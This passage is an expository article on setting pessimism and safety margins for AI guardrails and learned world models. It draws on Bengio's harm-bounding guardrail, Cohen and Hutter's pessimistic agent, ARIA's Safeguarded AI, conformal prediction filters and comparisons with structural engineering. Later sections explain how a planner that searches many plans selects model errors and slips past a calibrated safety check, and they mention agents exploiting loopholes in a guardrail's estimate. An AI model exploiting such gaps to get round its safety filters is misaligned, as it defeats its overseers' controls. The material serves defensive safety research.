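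There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely, so the true list has a prior probability of about 0.001. The mathematical guarantee is that the upper limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is zero or less for any α above about 0.001. In practice, the guardrail overestimated harm much more often than this guarantee requires. But at high α, it usually underestimated harm for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, and the overestimates came mainly from safer actions. Counting how often the estimate was too high would therefore make the guardrail look better than it was.

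### From risk per step to risk per episode

One guardrail in the experiment "cheated" by using the true theory, so it made no errors about the world. With a threshold of 0.1, its agent still often died. The threshold applies to a single step, and if every action in a 25-step episode has a 0.1 probability of causing death, the agent's chance of dying is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^25 = 0.93

To keep the risk for the whole episode at 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.0004 per step. The number of steps matters here in the same way as the reference period does for a building:

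| Number of actions | Total risk at 1 in 1,000 per action | Risk per action that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 10 million |

The conversion assumes that the risk stays the same at every step, even after the agent has survived the earlier ones. This may be false when the risk comes from ignorance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lever always explodes and a 90% chance that it never does. The risk of the first pull is 0.1, but after one safe pull no risk remains, so the risk over 25 pulls is 0.1 instead of the 0.93 that the conversion gives.

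A designer can use the formulas to set both parameters of the bandit's guardrail from one target. The risk over an episode is at most δ, which covers the chance that the upper limit fails, plus 25 times the threshold. To keep the total below 1%, the designer could allow half of it for each part. The threshold would then be 0.0002, and α would have to be below 0.005/1,024, or about 0.000005.

Bengio and colleagues varied α and the threshold and reported what happened, rather than choosing the settings this way. An α of 0.000005 would be at the end of the range where the guardrail blocked almost everything. The theoretical limit is much looser than the guardrail's actual behaviour, so a designer who relied on it would make the guardrail much more cautious than the target requires. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the plausibilities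 and of finding the worst theory quickly enough to check each action.

### An agent that is pessimistic itself

Four years earlier, Cohen and Hutter (2020) had made the agent itself pessimistic in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks its world models by plausibility and keeps just enough of the top ones to cover a set share of its total belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models. In the example with five theories, a 95% agent would consider A, B and C, and a 99% agent would also consider D.

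The agent also sometimes lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose the next action. It does so when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward, or when every action has a worst-case reward of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

Unlike the bandit's guardrail, this agent doesn't need information about what counts as harm. For any event that has never happened, Cohen and Hutter imagine a copy of the true world model in which the event makes all future rewards zero. Until the event happens, the copy predicts everything as well as the true model does, so no evidence can favour the true model. An agent that considers enough models will therefore include the copy and avoid the event, even if its designers never thought of that event. But the event must be simple enough for the agent's models to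 detect.

If s is the share of belief that the agent covers and w is the prior on the copy, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − s)/w

This has almost the same form as the condition on α. If w is 0.001 and the acceptable failure probability is 1%, the uncovered share, 1 − s, can be at most 0.00001, so the agent has to be 99.999% pessimistic. A 95% setting gives no guarantee unless the prior on the copy is above 5%.

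An agent that avoids everything new also misses new things that are good. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent is a mathematical ideal that a computer could run only with very simple sets of models. They don't recommend a particular value of s.

### Does anyone set the pessimism from a target?

None of these groups' main publications from 2025 and 2026 calculates a pessimism setting from a target probability of failure. They define where such a number would go but leave others to choose it.

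Bengio now co-leads LawZero, a research organisation developing a "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict events without goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, he suggests using it as a guardrail that rejects an AI agent's harmful actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It defines "dangerous" by a safety threshold that comes from outside the theory.

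Their guardrail also measures risk differently from the 2024 one. It compares the predicted harm from giving an answer with the predicted harm from withholding it, and blocks the answer if the difference in log-odds is too large. Log-odds are the logarithm of an event's odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the limit allows the odds of harm to double, the guardrail allows a risk of up to about 0.2% when withholding the answer carries a 0.1% risk, and up to about 18% when withholding it carries a 10% risk. A designer therefore can't convert the limit into a probability of failure without knowing the risk of withholding the answer.

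The 2026 predictor estimates the Bayesian posterior, which weighs every theory by its plausibility, whereas the 2024 guardrail used the worst theory that passed a cut-off. The safety argument is also relative to that posterior. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, the errors a margin of pessimism is supposed to absorb.

The British government's research agency ARIA has funded a £59 million programme on the same general approach. Its original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper" that would allow an AI system to operate only with a proof that its risk was low enough. In one example, the system may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This number is illustrative and has no reference period. If it covered fifty years, it would be stricter than the American target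 for buildings under gravity loads, but if it applied to each day separately, the risk over a year would be about 3.6%. Elsewhere the plan writes the limit as "p%" and leaves the acceptable level of risk to collective deliberation.

ARIA later stopped funding specialised AI for this work and expanded its mathematical tools instead, because general AI models had improved faster than expected, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, keeps the idea of an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but gives no number. The plan includes research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks. It also says that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

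The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, totalling £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure. The agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although it still hopes to reach areas such as energy and transport later. A power grid controller needs a target probability of failure because demand and weather vary, whereas a proof that a program has no memory errors doesn't need one. The change therefore postpones the applications that would have required someone to choose a target and calibrate a model to it.

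Robotics engineers have methods for being deliberately conservative about which states are safe. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that nobody has yet applied these methods systematically to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many AI agents.

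## Can the pessimism be calibrated on data to a target failure probability?

Engineers derive a load factor from the ratio of real loads to the load in the code. The developers of a world model can do the same with the ratio of real outcomes to predicted ones, if they hold some cases out of training for the comparison. They can collect this data faster than structural engineers can, because a robot makes many predictions a minute and the outcomes follow within seconds.

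### The engineering recipe, step by step

Suppose that a warehouse robot uses a world model to predict how far it will roll before it stops. Its developers could set a margin on that prediction in four steps:

1. Record a set of stops that played no part in training, and divide each true stopping distance by the predicted one.
2. Take the median of these ratios as the bias, and the standard deviation of their logarithms as the spread.
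3. Choose an acceptable probability that the robot rolls too far, and look up the matching β.
4. Compute the multiplier as bias × exp(β × spread).

The robot may then move only if the free space ahead is at least the predicted distance times the multiplier.

If the median ratio is 1, the spread is 0.30 and the target is 1 in 1,000, then β is 3.09 and the multiplier is exp(3.09 × 0.30), or about 2.5. If true distances were typically 10% longer than predicted, the multiplier would rise to 2.8. The target applies to stops where the free space barely meets the rule, just as a code's β applies to a beam that barely passes. The calculation assumes that the robot measures the free space exactly. If that measurement had a spread of 0.10, the combined spread would be √(0.30² + 0.10²), or 0.32, and the multiplier would be 2.7.

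The result is very sensitive to the spread. If the true spread is 0.45, a multiplier of 2.5 is only about two standard deviations above the median, and the robot rolls too far in about 1 stop in 50, twenty times the target rate. Meeting the target would require a multiplier of 4.0.

Too little data can cause part of such an error. From fifty stops, the developers could estimate a spread of 0.30 when the true value was anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.37, which corresponds to failure rates from 1 in 9,600 to 1 in 160. A larger error is likely if they test on dry floors and the robot later works on wet ones. The recipe also assumes a lognormal curve, and different curves that fit the same tests can differ enormously in the tail.

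The ratio must also describe an outcome that matters for safety. A model can predict most of a scene well and still lose track of an obstacle in the robot's path. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone.

### Setting the margin from ranked errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the margin without assuming any curve. The developers collect n past errors, rank them from smallest to largest, and use the k-th smallest as the margin, where p is the acceptable chance that a new error exceeds it and

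k = (n + 1)(1 − p), rounded up

With 99 past errors and a p of 5%, k is 95. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those places are above the 95th past error. The chance that the new error exceeds the margin is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of errors. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the margin is then wider.

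The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one would have been just as likely in any other order. This is true if all of them come independently from the same conditions, but not if the developers calibrate in summer and the robot works in winter.

The method also needs a lot of data for strict targets. If k is larger than n, no recorded error is large enough, and the only valid margin is infinite. The margin is finite only if n is at least 1/p − 1, so a guarantee of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 calibration cases, and a guarantee of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999. A lognormal curve fitted to only fifty stops can give a multiplier for 1 in 1,000, but only because the curve's assumed shape fills in the tail that the data lack.

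With 9,999 calibration cases, the margin is the largest error on record, and it guarantees a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only on average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. For the set they did draw, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 is (1 − 0.0001)^9,999, or 37%. By the 3/n rule, they need about 30,000 cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

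### A ball, a maze and a target of 2%

Roboticists have applied conformal prediction to safety filters, which check each action a controller proposes and replace dangerous actions with a backup, such as braking. The filters in these studies use learned world models, which compress camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predict how that state will change.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests three such filters in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal, and a randomly placed block is visible only in the camera images. An action counts as a hazard if it, or the braking after it, makes the ball touch the block or a wall. A classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter brakes if the score reaches a threshold.

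The target was to accept no more than 2% of hazards. The researchers took one hazard from each of 598 calibration episodes and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, because 2% of 599 is just under 12. The three filters differed in how the labels "safe" and "hazard" entered the training:

| Use of the safety labels | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
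|---|---|---|---|
| Train only a classifier on top of the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| Also train the world model itself | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Train a separate image encoder for the filter | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three filters met the target to within sampling error, so the calibration worked. But the first two world models' latent states held little information about the block's position, and their filters refused about twice as many safe actions as the third model's filter.

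The first two filters also met the target only on average. They accepted more than a tenth of the hazards that the block caused, but made up for it by catching nearly all the collisions with walls. The single American snow factor had a similar flaw, because the risk was reasonable on average across the country but higher in Baltimore.

Lowering the target failure probability from 2% to 0.2% made the filters refuse more safe actions. The share refused rose from 16% to 28% for the best filter and from 30% to 67% for the first filter. With 598 hazards, 0.2% is close to the strictest target the method allows.

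A 2% miss rate can produce a much higher failure rate per episode. About one in six of the random actions in the data was a hazard, so a filter that misses 2% of hazards would let one through roughly every 300 actions. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one in an episode of 60 actions would be about 18%. To aim for a given failure probability per episode, a designer would also need to know how often the controller proposes hazards.

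When Mootz and colleagues ran the planner with the best filter, collisions fell from 48% of episodes to 7%, and the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as without a filter. With the other two filters, it reached 39% and 32%. But the researchers had calibrated on random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't formally cover actions that a planner chooses.

### Margins around a whole plan

A filter that checks one action at a time can't account for how errors build up over a plan. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) put a margin around every predicted state in a plan and required all the states within those margins to be safe.

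Calibrating each step to an error probability of p/T keeps the chance of an error outside the margins below p over T steps. For example, a 10% target over ten steps becomes 1% per step. This works even if the errors are related, because the chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. However, a ten-step plan needs about ten times as many calibration cases as a single step.

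They tested the method on simulated robot arms, with about 35 runs per task. In the next table, "no margin" means that the planner knew the safety rule but treated the model's predictions as exact:

| Task | Target | Safe runs, no margin | Safe runs, with margin | Goals reached, no safety rule | Goals reached, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm while avoiding certain joint angles | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
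| Carry a cube below a height limit | 10% | 31% | 94% | 83% | 97% |
| Move a rope over an obstacle with two arms | 40% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 89% |

For the cube and the rope, the margin made a large difference and had moderate downsides. But the targets were very loose by engineering standards, and 35 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 9%. Each target also covers only a single plan of five or ten steps, and the robot replans at every step, so the targets don't limit the risk over a whole run.

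Nath and colleagues took their calibration cases from the same expert demonstrations they used to train the models, because these situations resemble those the planner encounters, which supports exchangeability. But if the models were trained on the individual calibration cases, their errors on them would be smaller than on new ones, and the margins would be too narrow.

### Which error does the calibration limit?

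A conformal guarantee covers only the quantity that the developers ranked, which may not be the most important one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, designed a filter to also avoid dangers missing from the training data. They trained several models to make the same prediction and treated strong disagreement between them as a sign that the robot was in an unfamiliar situation. The filter avoids such situations as if they were known failures.

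In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. It failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with an ordinary filter, and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode 38% of actions, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the level of disagreement that counts as unfamiliar. They had no examples of unfamiliar dangers to rank, so they ranked the disagreement in familiar situations and chose a threshold that those situations would rarely exceed. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not missed dangers, and a designer couldn't have used it to choose the 20% failure rate in advance. They describe the guarantee as covering one component, not the whole system.

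Calibration also can't supply information that the model lacks. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that relied on a camera predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the short action sequences that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

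The developers of the camera-only filter could still lower its threshold until it caught most spills. But full and empty bottles look the same on camera, so the filter would also stop many harmless movements of empty bottles. Kim and colleagues calibrated their controller this way and found that the robot became safer but more conservative. Similarly, an engineer has to assume a low strength for an old beam that can't be inspected.

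### Adjusting the margin during use

A fixed margin becomes wrong when conditions change. Adaptive conformal inference is a version of the method that corrects the margin after every step. It keeps a working miss rate, p_t, and uses it in place of p when it picks the margin from the ranked errors. After each step, it updates the rate:

p_(t+1) = p_t + c(p − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and c is a step size the designer chooses. With a target of 10% and a c of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the margin, and a step without a miss raises the rate by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is a miss.

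This version doesn't need exchangeability. For targets below 50%, the average miss rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

(1 − p + c) / (cT)

however the errors arise. After 1,000 steps with the settings above, the average must be between 8.1% and 11.9%.

The rule works poorly for rare failures. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and the same step size, a single miss pushes the working rate below zero, where the margin is infinite, and the rate takes about 980 steps without a miss to become positive again. The filter would meet its target on average by alternating between normal operation and long periods of refusing everything. The rule also learns only from misses, which is acceptable if a miss is a harmless prediction error but not if it is an accident.

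Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, used the rule to adjust the threshold at which a simulated car switches from its normal controller to a cautious one. Each figure is an average over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54 | 1.0 |
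| Adaptive, 20% target | 36 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 20 | 0.8 |

Most of the loss in performance came from having a filter at all, and making the filter adaptive reduced it only slightly further. The target limits how often the car's safety estimate is too optimistic by more than the margin, while a step counts as unsafe if the learned safety estimate is below zero, whether or not the car hits anything, so the two measure different things. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

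Checking a learned estimate against itself can fail badly. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicts. The error signal that Huriot and colleagues use compares one estimate from the faulty model with another, so it stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. The disagreement signal from Seo and colleagues also barely changed, because all the models made the same wrong prediction.

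Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the next camera image. The adaptive rule turns recent distances into a radius, and the filter judges an action by the most dangerous state within that radius of the prediction. In the slippery zone, the radius grew at once and the car steered away in time.

They also tested the filter on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they delayed the camera images, the filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the next-best filter.

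The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the tomato task and only 30 calibration runs, it guarantees a 75% chance that the errors stay within the radius on at least 55% of steps in a long run. Cao and Bansal write that their method doesn't formally guarantee safety, and that even the limited guarantee on errors can fail because the filter's own interventions may lead to situations that the calibration runs didn't include.

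### How hard might the car ahead brake?

Automated driving depends on a different kind of margin, set by assumptions about other road users. A formal safety model can prove that a car will avoid a collision only if it assumes limits on what those road users will do. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, defines a minimum set of these assumptions as bounds on motion, such as the highest speed at which a pedestrian might cross or the hardest a car ahead might brake.

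The bounds should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Covering everything physically possible would often leave a car unable to move, since any pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road.

Changing one assumed bound can greatly change the gap a car needs to keep. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the rear car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²). If the rear car assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s², it needs a gap of less than half a metre. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, the rear car needs about 11 metres.

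Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took such bounds from nearly three hours of drone video of traffic on a German university campus. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this with real data. For each situation and type of road user, they used the most extreme value in the recordings. If the next case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, conformal prediction gives the chance that it will exceed that value, which is 1 in n + 1:

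| Road user ahead | Cases recorded | Hardest braking | Chance that the next case exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, van or bus | 328 | 2.0 m/s² | 1 in 329 |
| Cyclist | 132 | 2.5 m/s² | 1 in 133 |
| Motorcyclist | 17 | 1.9 m/s² | 1 in 18 |
| Pedestrian | 3 | 1.0 m/s² | 1 in 4 |

The four bounds look alike, but their failure probabilities differ widely because they depend only on how many cases the drone recorded. Certad and colleagues did not set a target risk, and they warn that the value for pedestrians may not be representative. Reducing the failure probability for cars to 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 cases, or about 90 hours of video at the same rate. Even then, that probability would apply only to similar traffic. Drivers on a quiet campus rarely make emergency stops, so a car that relied on the 2.0 m/s² bound on a motorway would follow much too closely.

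Another standard, ISO 21448, comes closer to requiring a target. It covers dangers that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a sensor works as designed but misreads a scene. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must argue that the remaining risk is "sufficiently low", evaluating known scenarios explicitly and using statistical tests for unknown ones. The standard also calls for data to derive acceptance criteria. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes a way to quantify the other vague phrase, "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

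To turn a bound into a collision risk, a developer also needs to know how often the situation occurs and how often a breach of the bound ends in a crash. If a car follows others 100 times a day and its bound fails once in 329 cases, it would meet harder braking than it assumed about once every three days. Most of those cases would be harmless, because the gap is usually larger than the minimum. The developer could estimate the harmless share from the same recordings, then raise the assumed braking until the expected number of crashes met the target.

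## Does the calibration survive a planner that searches for plans the model rates safe?

A calibrated margin holds only if the cases an AI system meets in use resemble the ones its developers tested. A planner, the software that chooses the system's actions, makes this less likely. It generates many plans, rates each one with the world model and carries out the plan with the best rating. A plan can get a good rating because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, so the plans it carries out are more likely than random test plans to be ones the model rates too favourably.

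Suppose a safety check misses one harmful plan in 1,000. If a planner tries 1,000 harmful plans and the check's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

The danger is greatest when harmful plans also score well on the task, as with the gambling machine whose highest rewards made it explode. If harmful plans score no better than safe ones, the planner will usually find a safe plan with a higher score.

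A larger margin can make up for the search, at least on paper. With the same lognormal error curve as before, the warehouse robot's multiplier of 2.5 would have to grow as follows:

| Harmful plans tried | Chance that at least one passes, at 1 in 1,000 each | Miss rate per plan that keeps the total at 1 in 1,000 | Multiplier for that miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 3.6 |
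| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 1 million | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 10 million | 4.8 |

The estimate that the multiplier less than doubles assumes the lognormal curve is accurate far beyond any data. Conformal prediction would need almost 10 million calibration cases for the last row.

Real searches also break the assumption of independence, which can make them either less or more likely to find an error than independent trials. The model tends to make the same error on similar plans, so 1,000 variations of one plan give the planner fewer chances to find an error than 1,000 very different plans. But most planners concentrate each round on the plans that rated best in the round before, which can lead them to an error much faster than random trials would.

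### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each value, with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average. With 1,000 equal options, the average shortfall would be about 3.2.

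The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the option that looks best is then often the best one. The disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant noticed an error in their simulation. A planner that has narrowed its search to similar plans is closer to the case of equal options, where the curse is strongest.

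Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It pulls each estimate towards the value the analyst expected beforehand. In the simplest case, the adjusted estimate keeps a fraction A/(A + B) of its distance from that value, where A is the variance of the true values and B is the variance of the errors. In the three-option example A is zero, so all three estimates shrink to zero and the disappointment disappears. With the right A and B, the adjustment works however many options there are. For a world model, B has to be the variance of the errors on plans the planner finds, and developers have usually measured those errors least.

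The guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory also withstands search in principle. With a low enough cut-off, its upper limit on harm covers every possible action at once, so trying more actions doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee requires an exact calculation over all the theories. A practical version would approximate that calculation with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues list ensuring that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the estimate as an open problem.

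Developers can introduce the same bias by choosing the smallest of several valid conformal margins. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* that this choice can invalidate the guarantee each margin had separately.

### When a longer search gives worse plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of its search. In one simulated task, Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the world model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples 300 more around those, and continues for 30 rounds.

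The plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even as the model's predictions kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

To see why, the researchers carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round and compared predicted with real results. At round 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two plans appeared in the real results. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

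They traced the problem to a mistake in the training data. In the camera images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the true change in position for each action. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the fault. Retraining on corrected positions cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%.

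The effect varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%, including two that lost none. These were failures to reach a goal, and the experiment included no safety check, but a planner that selects plans by their predicted risk of harm would be open to the same kind of error.

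Looking more closely at the model's predictions didn't help much. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for separating failed plans from successful ones. Those based on predictions, such as the distance between the predicted outcome and the training data, reached at most 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked right.

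A mathematical result suggests that better training can reduce such errors but rarely remove them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers an agent that can choose from a continuous range of policies, or rules for acting. It proves that an imperfect model ranks some worse policy above a better one, unless its errors leave the ranking unchanged. The misranking may be too small to matter, but the paper's simplest limit on its size grows with the square of the planning horizon. To keep that limit the same while planning ten times as far ahead, the model needs a hundredth of the error per step.

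### Shared errors and old statistics

A company may run thousands of copies of one AI system, all with the same world model. Suppose that 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in some unusual situation. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more fail is about 1 in 9 million. If they share a single error, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99.9% chance that none does. On average, one copy fails in both cases, so the failure rate per copy does not measure the risk of a mass failure.

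Shared errors also weaken backup checks. Two independent checks that each miss 1 harmful plan in 1,000 would together miss 1 in a million, but two copies of the same check still miss 1 in 1,000. Separately trained models may fall between these rates. When Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five versions of the Wall model disagreed, success rose from 39% to 61%, compared with 82% for the model with corrected data.

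Structures can share errors too. In American Scientist (2004), the engineer Henry Petroski describes two footbridges, in Paris and London, that swayed so much that the authorities closed them within days of opening. One was an arch and the other a suspension bridge, but their designers had assumed, like other footbridge designers, that they could ignore the sideways forces of people walking. According to Firth's *Learning from history*, bridge designers quickly adopted steel box girders in the 1960s, and in 1970 two such bridges collapsed during construction, killing 39 people. Bridges still differ in their sites, materials and builders, whereas copies of a program share every error. But a developer can correct all the copies with one update, while engineers have to strengthen bridges one at a time.

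Error statistics also go out of date, as wave statistics did in the Gulf of Mexico. Statisticians measure a change in conditions by the total variation distance, d, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. In the worst case, a calibrated failure rate of p rises to p + d. With a target of 1 in 1,000, a d of 0.01 allows a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the target. *C-GRPO* (2026), a study of calibration in the training of language models, gives a limit of this kind and reports much better results than the limit guarantees, even on very different questions. But those questions came from a fixed test, and a planner that searches for errors could push the results closer to the limit.

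An AI system can also change its surroundings by changing its own behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches, a reaction that the car's predictor ignored. A margin calibrated only once was meant to contain the pedestrian's path in 90% of runs, but it contained almost none of the paths once the car drove differently. A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a collision, particularly when the pedestrian is moving away. In a second simulation, with drones trained to avoid each other, none of the tested methods led to a collision.

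### Do engineers exploit their own formulas?

Structural designers also design close to the limit, since a beam stronger than it needs to be to pass costs more than necessary. Calibration accounts for this, because committees compute β for designs that only just pass. It doesn't account for a designer who compares many kinds of structure and chooses whichever does best under the formulas.

Suppose ten kinds of steel member are equally strong for their weight, and the strength formula for each has an independent error of 6%, the scatter Galambos gave between theory and tests. The member with the highest calculated strength would then be about 9% weaker than its formula predicts. For the steel floor beam with a failure probability of 1 in 830, that would raise the probability to roughly 1 in 240. A search over 1,000 kinds would raise it to roughly 1 in 55. In practice, the effect is small because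 designers have only a few well-tested formulas to choose from.

The danger grows when designers move beyond the range of those tests. P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 accidents in *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977). Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* summarises their findings on five groups of bridge failures between 1847 and about 1970. Each design followed accepted practice at the time. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in early bridges of a type became decisive as designers made later ones longer or lighter.

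The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in a 42-mile-an-hour wind in 1940, is the best-known example. In the nineteenth century, John Roebling had stiffened his suspension bridges with trusses and extra cables because he knew wind had destroyed earlier ones. Later designers saw no such failures and gradually removed the stiffening, as each successful bridge seemed to justify a slimmer one. The deck at Tacoma weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and its ratio of length to width was more than twice as large. The government inspector of the Dee Bridge, which fell in 1847, disliked its design but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to work.

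Sibly and Walker chose these bridges because they had failed, so the cases can't show how often engineers extend a design successfully. They noted that the failures came roughly 30 years apart, but offered that interval only as a point for discussion. The cases do show that human designers can optimise a design until it fails in a way their formula doesn't account for. But this took decades, and each new bridge gave the designers a chance to notice a problem, whereas the planner in the Wall task rated 9,000 plans before carrying one out.

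### What would each remedy need?

The most direct remedy is to calibrate on plans the planner proposes. This requires the true outcomes of those plans, including harmful ones, so developers need either a simulator that doesn't share the model's errors or a way to try the plans safely. The new margin also changes which plans the planner chooses. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes the same point about control policies. A threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, and the next one needs an added allowance.

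Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate this allowance from how much the plan changes and how strongly others can react to the change. In the drone simulation, the margin started at 8 metres. The first calibration gave about 1.3 metres, but the rule reduced the margin only to 3.8, and the margin reached about 1 metre after several more rounds. In the car simulation, the method kept the pedestrian's path within the margin in at least 90% of runs, while recalibrating without the allowance failed in the early rounds. The method needs a safe starting margin, a known limit on how strongly others react, and hundreds of new runs after each change.

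Developers can also retrain the model on the planner's trajectories, as Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) propose in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. This reduces the model's errors, but the retrained model needs a new calibration.

Another approach limits how far a new policy may depart from one with a known record. If a system is never more than ten times as likely as a safe policy to take any given action in the same situation, its rate of harm can't be more than ten times as high. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data to choose this limit. They start very low and raise it until going further would push the estimated risk, with an allowance for limited data, above the target.

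In a test on artificial sequences that imitate protein design, over 80% of an unrestricted model's proposals eventually broke the rules. The method held this rate to the chosen level, but the designs improved only at levels above 60%, which is far too loose for a safety system. The method also requires a safe policy to start from, known probabilities for every action, and stable conditions, and its guarantee is an average over possible deployments. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for a guarantee on the particular policy that developers deploy, but that guarantee holds only in the limit of large amounts of data.

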